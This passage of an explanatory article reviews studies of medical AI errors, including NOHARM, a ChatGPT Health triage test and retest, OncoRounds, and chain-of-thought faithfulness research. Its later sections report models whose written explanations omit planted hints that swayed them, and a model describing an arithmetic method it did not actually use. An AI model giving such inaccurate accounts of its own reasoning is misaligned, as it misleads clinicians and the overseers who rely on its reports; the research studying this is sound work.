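| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither |
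| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it (commission) |

The further a rating is from the middle, the worse the potential harm. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error only if all three physicians considered it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and its answer contained no errors. The team's example of a weaker answer came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, which described trying the drug again, more slowly and with other drugs to prevent a reaction, as reasonable.

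Each model also gets an overall score, in which a mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Suppose the experts had listed three appropriate actions for the patient whose pneumonia looked like influenza: a chest X-ray (severe harm if omitted), a phone call the next day (moderate) and advice to drink fluids (mild). An assistant recommends the call and the fluids, along with a cough medicine that the experts rated mildly inappropriate. Precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it recommended:

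precision = (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1 + 1) = 90%

recall = (8 + 1) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1) ≈ 27%

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, about 42% here. Nearly everything the assistant recommended was sensible, but it left out the X-ray.

Real models fail in much the same way. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors in the first version of the study and more than 80% in the revision. Part of this comes from the scoring, because the grading software often counts an action as omitted if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which might seem outside the scope of the question, even to a doctor. The severe omissions are harder to dismiss, because three physicians had agreed that leaving out those actions could seriously harm the patient.

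The main analysis in the revised version covers 20 general and medical LLMs and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. But in a different test, Vishwanath and Oermann (2025) found that general models did better than specialised ones, so the ranking probably depends on the questions. According to Doximity, which makes a competing tool, researchers have since tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on NOHARM.

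### Counting errors or counting cases

Wu's team also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. The worst models did better than this adviser on some measures and worse on others. The table gives the figures from the first version.

| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advising nothing | 29 | About 29 |
| Worst models | About 40 | Fewer than 29 |

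The researchers expressed the right-hand column as a "number needed to harm". For advising nothing, it was 3.5, meaning that one patient in every 3.5 could have come to severe harm. Every model did better than that. The worst models' 40 severe errors must therefore have occurred in fewer than 29 cases, which is possible because a model can make several severe errors about the same patient.

The number of cases with at least one severe error is more useful to a hospital deciding whether an assistant is better than no advice, since one such error may be enough to injure a patient. A developer trying to improve the model would learn more from counting every error, because a count of cases treats an answer with four dangerous recommendations the same as an answer with one.

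In the revised version, advising nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, up from about 29% in the first. The increase must come from changes in how the team prepared or scored the cases, because doing nothing cannot have become more dangerous in a few months. Comparing an old model's rate from the first version with a new model's rate from the revision would therefore be misleading.

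The first version included a comparison with ten physicians. For the revision, the team ran a randomised study with 101 generalist doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many of the models on their own. This is fairly good evidence that leading models give more complete written advice on such cases than generalists do. It is weaker evidence about care, because doctors may do things for real patients that they would not bother to write down for a study.

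### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would send people to an emergency department when they needed one. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 60 vignettes based on 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with measurements, such as laboratory results, and one with only symptoms and history.

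The team then created 16 versions of each vignette, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the chatbot, such as a relative playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. According to the study log, the model behind the tool was a version of GPT-5 mini. In each response, the tool had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

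In the half of the vignettes that had a single correct answer, the chatbot did best with problems of intermediate urgency. It overstated the urgency for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home and understated it for 52% of those who needed an emergency department, an error known as under-triage.

The chatbot sometimes identified a danger in its explanation but gave advice that did not reflect it. One patient's blood results indicated diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid that requires emergency treatment. The chatbot wrote that the pattern was "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In an asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

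The 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two diseases. After peer reviewers questioned this, the researchers added four better-known emergencies. The table shows how many responses failed to send the patient to an emergency department.

| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
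| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. If the researchers had included all six emergencies from the start, the headline failure rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include. The results suggest that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble when the danger came from how the illness was likely to develop.

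The study also found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing the crisis line notice intended for people at risk of suicide. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, the notice appeared in all 16 responses if the message contained no measurements, but in none of the 16 if it included laboratory results and vital signs.

### Objections and a retest

In the study's published peer reviews, one reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations had barely affected the answers, so the researchers had not really run 960 separate tests. Reviewers also doubted that patients would write such orderly messages, or that many people having an emergency would consult a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance. The prompt required the chatbot to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

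Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed uniform messages to isolate the effect of each variation. They also argued that the true error rate was probably higher, since real patients give less complete information. Their emergency results give this argument little support, because the chatbot under-triaged asthma and ketoacidosis in 18 of 32 responses when it had measurements and in 15 of 32 when it did not.

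OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer does little to answer the study's findings, because people still ask the chatbot how urgently they need care.

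The point about updates is fair, because the January results describe a product that has since changed. In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, performed comparably to its frontier models on the company's own health tests (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). A month later, it announced a space for medical records in ChatGPT (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026).

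In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

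| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answer format had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on accuracy in the emergency cases. In free text, the models typically told these patients to get medical help that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The four-point scale has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders put this advice in the less urgent category, which counted as under-triage.

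Forcing a model to choose from lettered answers can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

The retest is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It does not refute the finding about ChatGPT Health, which may behave differently from the models that Fraile Navarro's team tested. The team also acknowledges that changing the format may change the advice as well as its score. Their test, like the original prompt, stopped after one answer, so the patient could not reply even though 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report.

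### What happens when people use the models

A chatbot that does well on a vignette may still fail a person who describes the problem badly or misunderstands the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario, imagined being the patient, and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Some had help from the 2024 models GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

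When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Most of the diagnostic failures therefore arose in the conversation. Participants left out important details, and sometimes a model mentioned the right condition but the participant did not choose it. Missing a correct suggestion in this way would be a diagnostic error under the National Academies' definition, which includes failures of communication. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but researchers need to test them with people to find out.

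### The right diagnosis and the right list

Error rates also depend on the stage of the diagnostic process. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models, including the latest versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the time of submission. They presented 29 published cases in stages, first giving the patient's age, gender and symptoms, then adding examination findings and laboratory results. Medical students graded the answers.

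The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain what the doctor knows so far. A doctor who asks for help early on needs that list. A model that could recognise pneumonia after an X-ray would not have helped Physician A, whose patient had a cough and a mild fever and had not yet had one.

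Both results need some caution. The cases had already been published, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make their final diagnoses look better. Graders also have to decide how complete a list must be. If one missing disease is enough to fail a list, many of the 80% that failed could still be helpful to a doctor.

### The models of late 2026

The most recent results come from the *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test by Cortico, which builds clinical software. Each model reads a summary of a synthetic patient's visit to a family doctor and decides whether the patient needs prompt attention. Of the 900 patients, 640 have a serious problem.

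Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol was too small to be meaningful. According to Cortico's summary, the six best models missed between 1.9% and 2.5% of the serious cases and raised false alarms for 27% to 29% of the others. GPT-5.2, an older model, also missed about 2% of the serious cases, but it raised false alarms for 40% of the others. On this test, newer models have improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

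Even the lower false-alarm rate would be a burden in an ordinary clinic, where few patients are seriously ill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a serious problem. A model that misses 2% of them and raises false alarms for 28% of the rest would miss one patient and correctly flag 49. It would also flag 266 people who did not need prompt attention, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

Cortico's scoring penalizes a missed serious case seven times as heavily as a false alarm. To stop models from scoring well by flagging everyone, it gives 0 to a policy that marks every patient as a possible heart attack. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 out of 100, but the patients are synthetic, and some of the tested models helped write the scoring rules or the literature review behind them.

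### Vignettes and real patients

A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists recent comparisons of doctors and AI and notes that most rely on simulated cases. The writer of a simulated case does some of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include. In the ChatGPT Health test, the patients reported exact symptom durations and numbers of inhaler doses, which few people would do while struggling to breathe.

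NOHARM's consultations are closer to practice, but Wu's team added missing details where the specialists needed them. The team also made ten variants of each case by changing details that the specialists thought should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, which suggests that testing on tidy cases overstates how well the models perform.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions to be unsafe. The physicians saw only the text and did not know what the patients went on to do. Measuring actual harm requires following patients, as researchers have done at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya.

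### Disputed answers

To calculate any error rate, researchers must assume that somebody knows the right answer. The three physicians who set the correct urgency for the ChatGPT Health vignettes agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.90). But all three worked from guidelines that one of them had collected for each vignette, so their agreement partly reflects the shared material.

In the retest, an independent physician reviewed 15 contested answers and chose a level of urgency within the original study's accepted range for only six. The physician disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department immediately. If that judgement is right, the advice given in most of the 33 "missed" emergencies was defensible. Ramaswamy's team would reply that low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and a weak peak flow were signs of impending respiratory failure.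 That argument is stronger for the version of the case with measurements than for the one without, in which the patient reported none of these signs.

Cortico had to correct an earlier version of its test, which took its answer key from a public dataset that gives every patient with the same disease the same severity. In a later review of the literature, about two-thirds of the answers the test had penalised were judged safe. The company then changed the rules and set aside the contentious cases. This makes the remaining answer key more reliable, but it also removes some of the cases in which doctors most need help.

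### Models as graders

Reading thousands of answers takes too long for most physicians, so researchers often have another LLM grade them. Its reliability depends on what they ask it to judge. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which different models gave answers absolute scores and agreed barely better than chance, at about 0.04 on a statistic similar to kappa. NOHARM's grader did much better, agreeing with physicians at 0.80 on a weighted version of kappa, slightly above the 0.78 that the physicians reached with each other.

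The two statistics differ, but the tasks did too. NOHARM's grader only checks whether an answer includes a particular action, because physicians have already rated the harm of omitting it. A model that gives an absolute score also has to assess how much the omission matters. One remedy is to average the scores of a panel of models, as *No-Harm-Jury* does for 2,849 answers. Averaging reduces the effect of random disagreements but cannot correct a mistake that all the models share.

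A grader may also give higher scores to answers written by a model like itself. Wu and colleagues tested this with graders from different companies, and those built on Claude and Gemini still rated OpenAI's models highest.

### Compared with whom?

An error rate of 10% could be alarming or impressive, depending on how people do on the same cases. Ramaswamy's team did not give its vignettes to nurses or doctors under the same conditions. The physicians who set the standard can't serve as the comparison, because they had guidelines in front of them and their verdicts were correct by definition. Human error rates from ordinary care aren't comparable either, because ordinary care includes many easier cases.

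The right comparison also depends on what the person would have done without the AI. A patient who would otherwise have searched the web should be compared with Bean's control group, and a doctor who would otherwise have waited weeks for a specialist should be compared with the unaided doctors in NOHARM. Wu and colleagues make a similar point with their imaginary adviser, which is that delay and inaction can also harm patients.

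### Rare errors and the rule of three

The worst errors may be too rare to show up in a test. Suppose an assistant answers 300 independent cases without a severe error. If its true rate of severe error were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is therefore compatible with a rate of about one severe error in 100 cases.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. When no errors occur in a test of *n* cases, the upper limit for the true error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. In this example, that is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

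The rule works only if the cases are independent. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses about stroke and the other classic emergencies, which would put the upper limit on its error rate at 2.3%. But the responses came from 16 variations on each of eight vignettes, and the variations seldom changed the answer. Treating the test as eight independent cases raises the limit to about 31%.

NOHARM has a milder version of the same problem. With ten variants for each of its 100 cases, it contains 1,100 tasks, but the results for versions of the same case are strongly correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85. A standard formula converts the total into an equivalent number of independent cases:

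1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183

1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.85) ≈ 116

The variants help show whether a model's advice is stable, but researchers can learn little more about rare errors from them. Wu's team accounts for this by treating the original case as the unit when calculating confidence intervals.

Rare errors matter because so many people use these tools. OpenAI has said that about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT Health, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). If one in 10,000 of them received severely harmful advice, that would be 4,000 people a day. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent cases with no severe error. OpenAI might well replace the model before the researchers finished grading those cases.

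## Can an AI error be traced to its cause?

Researchers explaining why an AI assistant failed often borrow terms from medicine, writing that a model "anchored" on its first diagnosis or closed the case too early. These terms come from a theory of how people think, and when applied to a model they may describe only what its answers look like, not what caused the error. Hospitals need to know the cause because a model that gives too much weight to an earlier diagnosis needs a different remedy from one that loses track of a long record.

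### OncoRounds

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) used this vocabulary to explain the errors of 32 models. Their test, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, which a haematologist wrote from scratch so that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

The models received only the opening of each case and had to request further information, such as a blood count or a biopsy, one item at a time. Each case had three rounds: the first visit, the early days on a ward, and the final classification with genetic results. In each round, each model gave a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

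| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis correct | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34% | 49% | 47% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17% | 7% | 12% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. Every model did worst on the list of alternatives. Models that obtained more of the available data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). But in the last round, many models asked for only one or two items and left genetic results unread.

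In 630 complete pairings of a model with a case, 323 first diagnoses were wrong or only partly right, and 212 of these (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues call this persistence anchoring. They also write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but their figures are 65.6% and 49.2%, a ratio of about 1.3.

The correct answer also had to be more detailed from round to round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia, earned full marks in round 1. By round 3 the answer had to name relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, its subtype, its chromosome changes and its risk category. Of the 29 models that started correctly, 26 lost full marks. In the examples printed in the study, the models changed their diagnosis to leukaemia but left out part of the classification, which does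 not look like sticking to a first impression.

The 65.6% therefore includes models that had moved towards the right answer without reaching it. Braitsch and colleagues partly allow for this by saying the models anchored on a level of detail, not on the wrong disease. But a model that has not requested the genetic results cannot supply that detail, whether or not it has anchored.

Braitsch's team also graded the written reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full, using a ten-point scale designed for doctors' notes. In 91% of evaluations the reasoning scored at least 6, the usual threshold for high quality. The team writes in the abstract that these scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but reports a correlation of 0.56 in the results section.

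The correlation of 0.56 means that models with better written reasoning tended to be more accurate, and that differences in reasoning scores account for about 31% (0.56 squared) of the variation in accuracy. With only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It was also calculated across models, so a doctor cannot use it to judge whether a well-argued answer from one assistant is more likely to be right than a badly argued answer from the same assistant. High marks for reasoning were common even though most final diagnoses fell short, so well-written reasoning alone is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis.

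### Do the bias labels name a cause?

Claude Opus 4.6, which had ranked first in the test, also labelled the errors in the written reasoning, using terms from Pat Croskerry's account of how doctors make mistakes. It found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations, most often search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. One of the researchers checked a sample of 50 evaluations.

The study does not show that these three are "the dominant failure modes", as Braitsch and colleagues call them. More than half of the final diagnoses were incomplete or wrong, yet fewer than one evaluation in ten received a label. The labeling scheme left out incomplete investigations and missed findings because other parts of the study measured them, so it could not show that biases were more common than either of these problems.

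The labels also overlap. In one case, a 70-year-old man has a dark nodule on his ankle, and the correct diagnosis is a relapsed cancer. Three models settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a different cancer, in the first round. The grader labelled the error anchoring for Claude Sonnet 4.6, premature closure for Claude Opus 4.6 and availability bias for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it also wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking "anchors on Kaposi sarcoma". The physicians in Zwaan's experiment also had trouble agreeing on a label. In its notes, the grader compared the models' reasoning with the correct diagnosis, so hindsight may have influenced the grader too.

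In another case, the label "anchoring" may have hidden the cause of the error. Qwen3 Next 80B kept its diagnosis of a lymphoma-like complication of transplantation when the patient had a rare blood cancer, and the grader recorded severe anchoring. But the test had marked the model's first diagnosis "partially correct", and the model's reasoning refers to that feedback. The model then kept the diagnosis and changed the alternatives. A medical student might well respond to such feedback in the same way.

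Labels such as anchoring are better supported when researchers use them to predict errors instead of explaining them afterwards. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, built synthetic patients with up to four conditions each and had models interview them. To test for anchoring, they gave GPT-5.6 the same two-condition patients twice, opening the interview once with findings from each condition. The model found the condition that opened the interview about twice as often as the other. Only the opening had changed, so it caused the difference. A doctor can use this result without knowing what happens inside the model, by checking for a second condition that the patient did not mention first.

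Premature closure also has some predictive value. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define it entirely by behaviour, as committing to an answer when the information does not support one. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose an option about 70% of the time. A more cautious instruction reduced this to 48%.

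When open questions lacked important details, the models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases that looked harmless, but in only 5% to 36% of those that looked urgent. The risk of answering too soon is therefore greatest when a vague question does not sound alarming, such as one about a trembling hand.

These results do not show that premature closure is a single tendency. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of the five models on the multiple-choice questions (81% and 82% on the two sets) but the lowest (59%) on questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. If one tendency caused both kinds of error, the models should rank similarly on both tests.

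Attempts to induce a bias also do not always have an effect. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), a suggestion meant to cause anchoring left diagnostic accuracy at its baseline of 50% across 50 scenarios. A suggestion meant to cause premature closure lowered it to 48%, a difference of one scenario. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

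The main argument against the labels is that other causes can produce the same behaviour. Braitsch and colleagues suggest several themselves. By the last round, the record of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and models are worse at finding information in the middle of a long text. They also do worse when information arrives over many turns. They learn mainly from cases already written up in full, which give little practice in deciding what to ask.

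*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) compared the two ways of presenting a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-choice diagnosis was right in 69% of cases when it received all the information at once, and in 35% when it had to ask for it. The other five models also lost about half of their accuracy or more. This supports the explanations based on conversation but does not distinguish between them, because a model may have failed to ask for a fact, or may have received it and then lost track of it.

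Conversation also explains only part of the problem. In *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 identified the exact set of conditions for only 11% of one group of patients and 21% of the other when it had the full record, compared with 8% of both groups in interviews.

Terms such as anchoring are useful names for patterns in a model's answers, and some of these patterns are regular enough to warn doctors about. But naming a pattern does not explain why it occurs. To find that out, an investigator has to change the suspected cause and see whether the error goes away.

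### Rerunning the abscess case

An investigator can easily give a model the same case again with one detail changed, provided they have the right version of the model and start a new session each time. This isn't possible with a doctor, who would remember the patient. In the spinal abscess case, the scribe left out a recent injection and the assistant then failed to list an abscess. An investigator could rerun the case with the injection included and see whether the assistant lists an abscess.

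First, the investigator sets up the assistant as it was on the day of the error, with the same model version, settings, instructions and note. The investigator then decides, before running it, what counts as success, such as any mention of a spinal abscess or spinal infection.

Next, the investigator runs the original note many times, because most assistants can give different answers to the same question. The investigator then runs altered versions of the note, each with one change. Suppose the note also records the doctor's first impression, "probable muscle strain". After 50 runs of each version, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

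| Version of the note | Runs that list an abscess |
|---|---|
| As the scribe wrote it | 4 of 50 |
| Injection restored | 43 of 50 |
| Recent eye test added instead | 5 of 50 |
| "Probable muscle strain" removed | 15 of 50 |

The first row shows that this assistant usually failed when given this note. If 45 of the 50 runs had listed an abscess, the bad answer this patient got would have been rare, and correcting the note would have made little difference.

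Restoring the injection raises the rate from 8% to 86%, so the scribe's omission was a major cause of the assistant's error. The eye test, a control, shows that the improvement came from the injection and not merely from adding a sentence about a recent appointment.

The last row tests directly for anchoring. Without the doctor's first impression, the assistant lists an abscess more often, so those three words had been making it less likely to consider other diagnoses. They had less effect than the missing injection, but the hospital might still decide to keep first impressions out of the text it sends to the assistant.

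The same method can test the rival explanations from OncoRounds. The investigator could restore the injection but put it in the middle of a 20-page record. If the rate then fell from 43 to 20, the length of the record would be part of the problem. The investigator could also give the assistant the same facts over several messages. This would test whether it does worse in a conversation even when it doesn't have to ask for the facts.

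These tests would help determine whether the assistant made an error of its own, which the classification schemes left open. If it had missed the abscess even with the injection in the note, correcting the scribe would not have been enough. But clinicians would still have to decide whether back pain and a slight fever should have been reason enough to list an abscess, because that is a question about good practice.

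The tests also do not reveal why the doctor accepted the list. An investigator could show the same list to 50 other doctors, but they would not have met the patient or been working with a full waiting room.

### What single-change tests have found

Researchers have run similar tests on large sets of exam questions, mostly to find out whether the facts a model cites determine its answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions. They asked each question ten times to measure how consistent the answers were. Separately, they asked each model which clinical concepts it had relied on, removed these from the question one at a time and asked the question again.

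One question concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited all three. Removing the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but removing the small jaw and cleft palate did not. Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

The other three-quarters may still have been relevant, because a diagnosis supported by several findings may not depend on any single one. If a patient has a fever, crackles in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray, a good doctor will still diagnose pneumonia after someone deletes the crackles from the chart.

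Cited concepts changed the answer less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was incorrect (40%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. They suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that models usually get easy questions right, and easy questions tend to contain more clues than necessary, so the answer depends less on any one concept.

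Chance also makes an error harder to trace. One of the models, OpenBioLLM, departed from its usual answer in 27% of repeated runs of the unchanged question. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. An investigator who compared one run before and one run after the change could easily mistake this variation for an effect, which is why the abscess test needs many runs of the original note.

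In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited facts instead of deleting them. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

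In 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning omitted the new fact and the answer stayed the same. However, two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually right. It is more worrying that the reasoning so often omitted the new fact, because a doctor reading it would assume the model had taken that fact into account. Most of the 14 models were small or are now old, and current ones may do better.

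### Can a model explain its own error?

Asking the assistant why it left out the abscess would be much quicker, but its answer may not be a reliable record of what went wrong. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. ChatGPT Health, for example, has named a danger in its explanation and then given advice that ignored it. It is harder to notice when an explanation agrees with the answer but leaves out what produced it.

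Researchers look for such explanations by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint naming a wrong option to 100 medical questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. Explanations that omitted the hint would have given readers medical arguments for the wrong answer instead of the real reason for it.

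Planted hints resemble a real problem in medical records. If one doctor writes a wrong diagnosis in the record and others copy it forward, an assistant will read it much as it reads a hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence, one giving false evidence for a wrong answer and the other only asserting that the answer was right. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong answer 21% of the time after the false evidence and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. Attributing the assertion to the patient, instead of to an authority or to nobody, removed most of its effect.

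Linzmayer and Elhadad also compared the models' reasoning with the answers that users see. The reasoning mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of sentence, while the visible answers mentioned it in only 7% to 90%. The bare assertion misled GPT-5.4 more than any other kind of sentence, but the model's answers left it out 87% of the time. The full reasoning is therefore much more useful to an investigator than the short explanation at the end of an answer.

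Another LLM could use the reasoning to find misled answers. Given an open model's full reasoning and guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers. It never caught more than 32% from the visible answers alone.

Investigators can also experiment on the reasoning itself. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of reasoning in which a small open model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each piece off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model kept giving the wrong answer, the reasoning before the cut must have carried the sentence's influence.

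After false evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the reasoning. After a bare assertion, it did so nearly three-quarters of the way through. The later shift may partly reflect the model's usual tendency to settle on an answer near the end, since the researchers had no matching reasoning without the false evidence or assertion to compare it with. In the abscess case, the same technique could show roughly where the assistant's reasoning turned away from a spinal infection.

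Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is never enough on its own to explain a model's answer. They describe an experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one.

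Medical researchers often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked.

Barez and colleagues still see uses for written reasoning. They note other researchers' warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. They recommend using the reasoning for communication and monitoring, and checking it before treating it as an explanation. An investigator can therefore use it as evidence to be checked. If "muscle strain" appears five times in the assistant's reasoning, the investigator has good reason to remove those words from the note and run the case again.

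### What an investigator may not be able to see

Many hospitals could not carry out all of these tests. Developers of the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning. Of the 32 models in OncoRounds, 17 provided their full reasoning, six provided only a summary, and nine provided none. Investigators can still do reruns without the reasoning, but they lose their best source of ideas about what to change.

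A rerun also shows only which part of the input mattered, not why the model responds to it as it does. Some of the explanation lies in the training data, which developers rarely disclose. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on cases from online medical forums, and 84% of the models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended. Some of the older cases may have been in the training data, or the newer cases may have required newer medical knowledge. Outsiders cannot check the first possibility without access to the data.

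In the same study, two methods of looking for a cause led to different conclusions. When Yan and colleagues classified the models' errors, the largest group (35% to 48%) involved failing to adapt medical knowledge to the particular patient, and they concluded that factual knowledge was not the main problem. But when they gave the models relevant medical evidence, the models regained much of their lost performance, and they concluded that the failures came from gaps in knowledge. The second finding is stronger evidence about causes because it came from changing what information the models had and measuring the result.

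Developers also withdraw old versions, sometimes before a hospital has discovered the error. The abscess took six days to appear, but a missed cancer could take a year. If the investigator reruns the note on a newer model and it lists an abscess 48 times out of 50, the hospital learns that its current patients are safer in this respect, but not why the old model failed.

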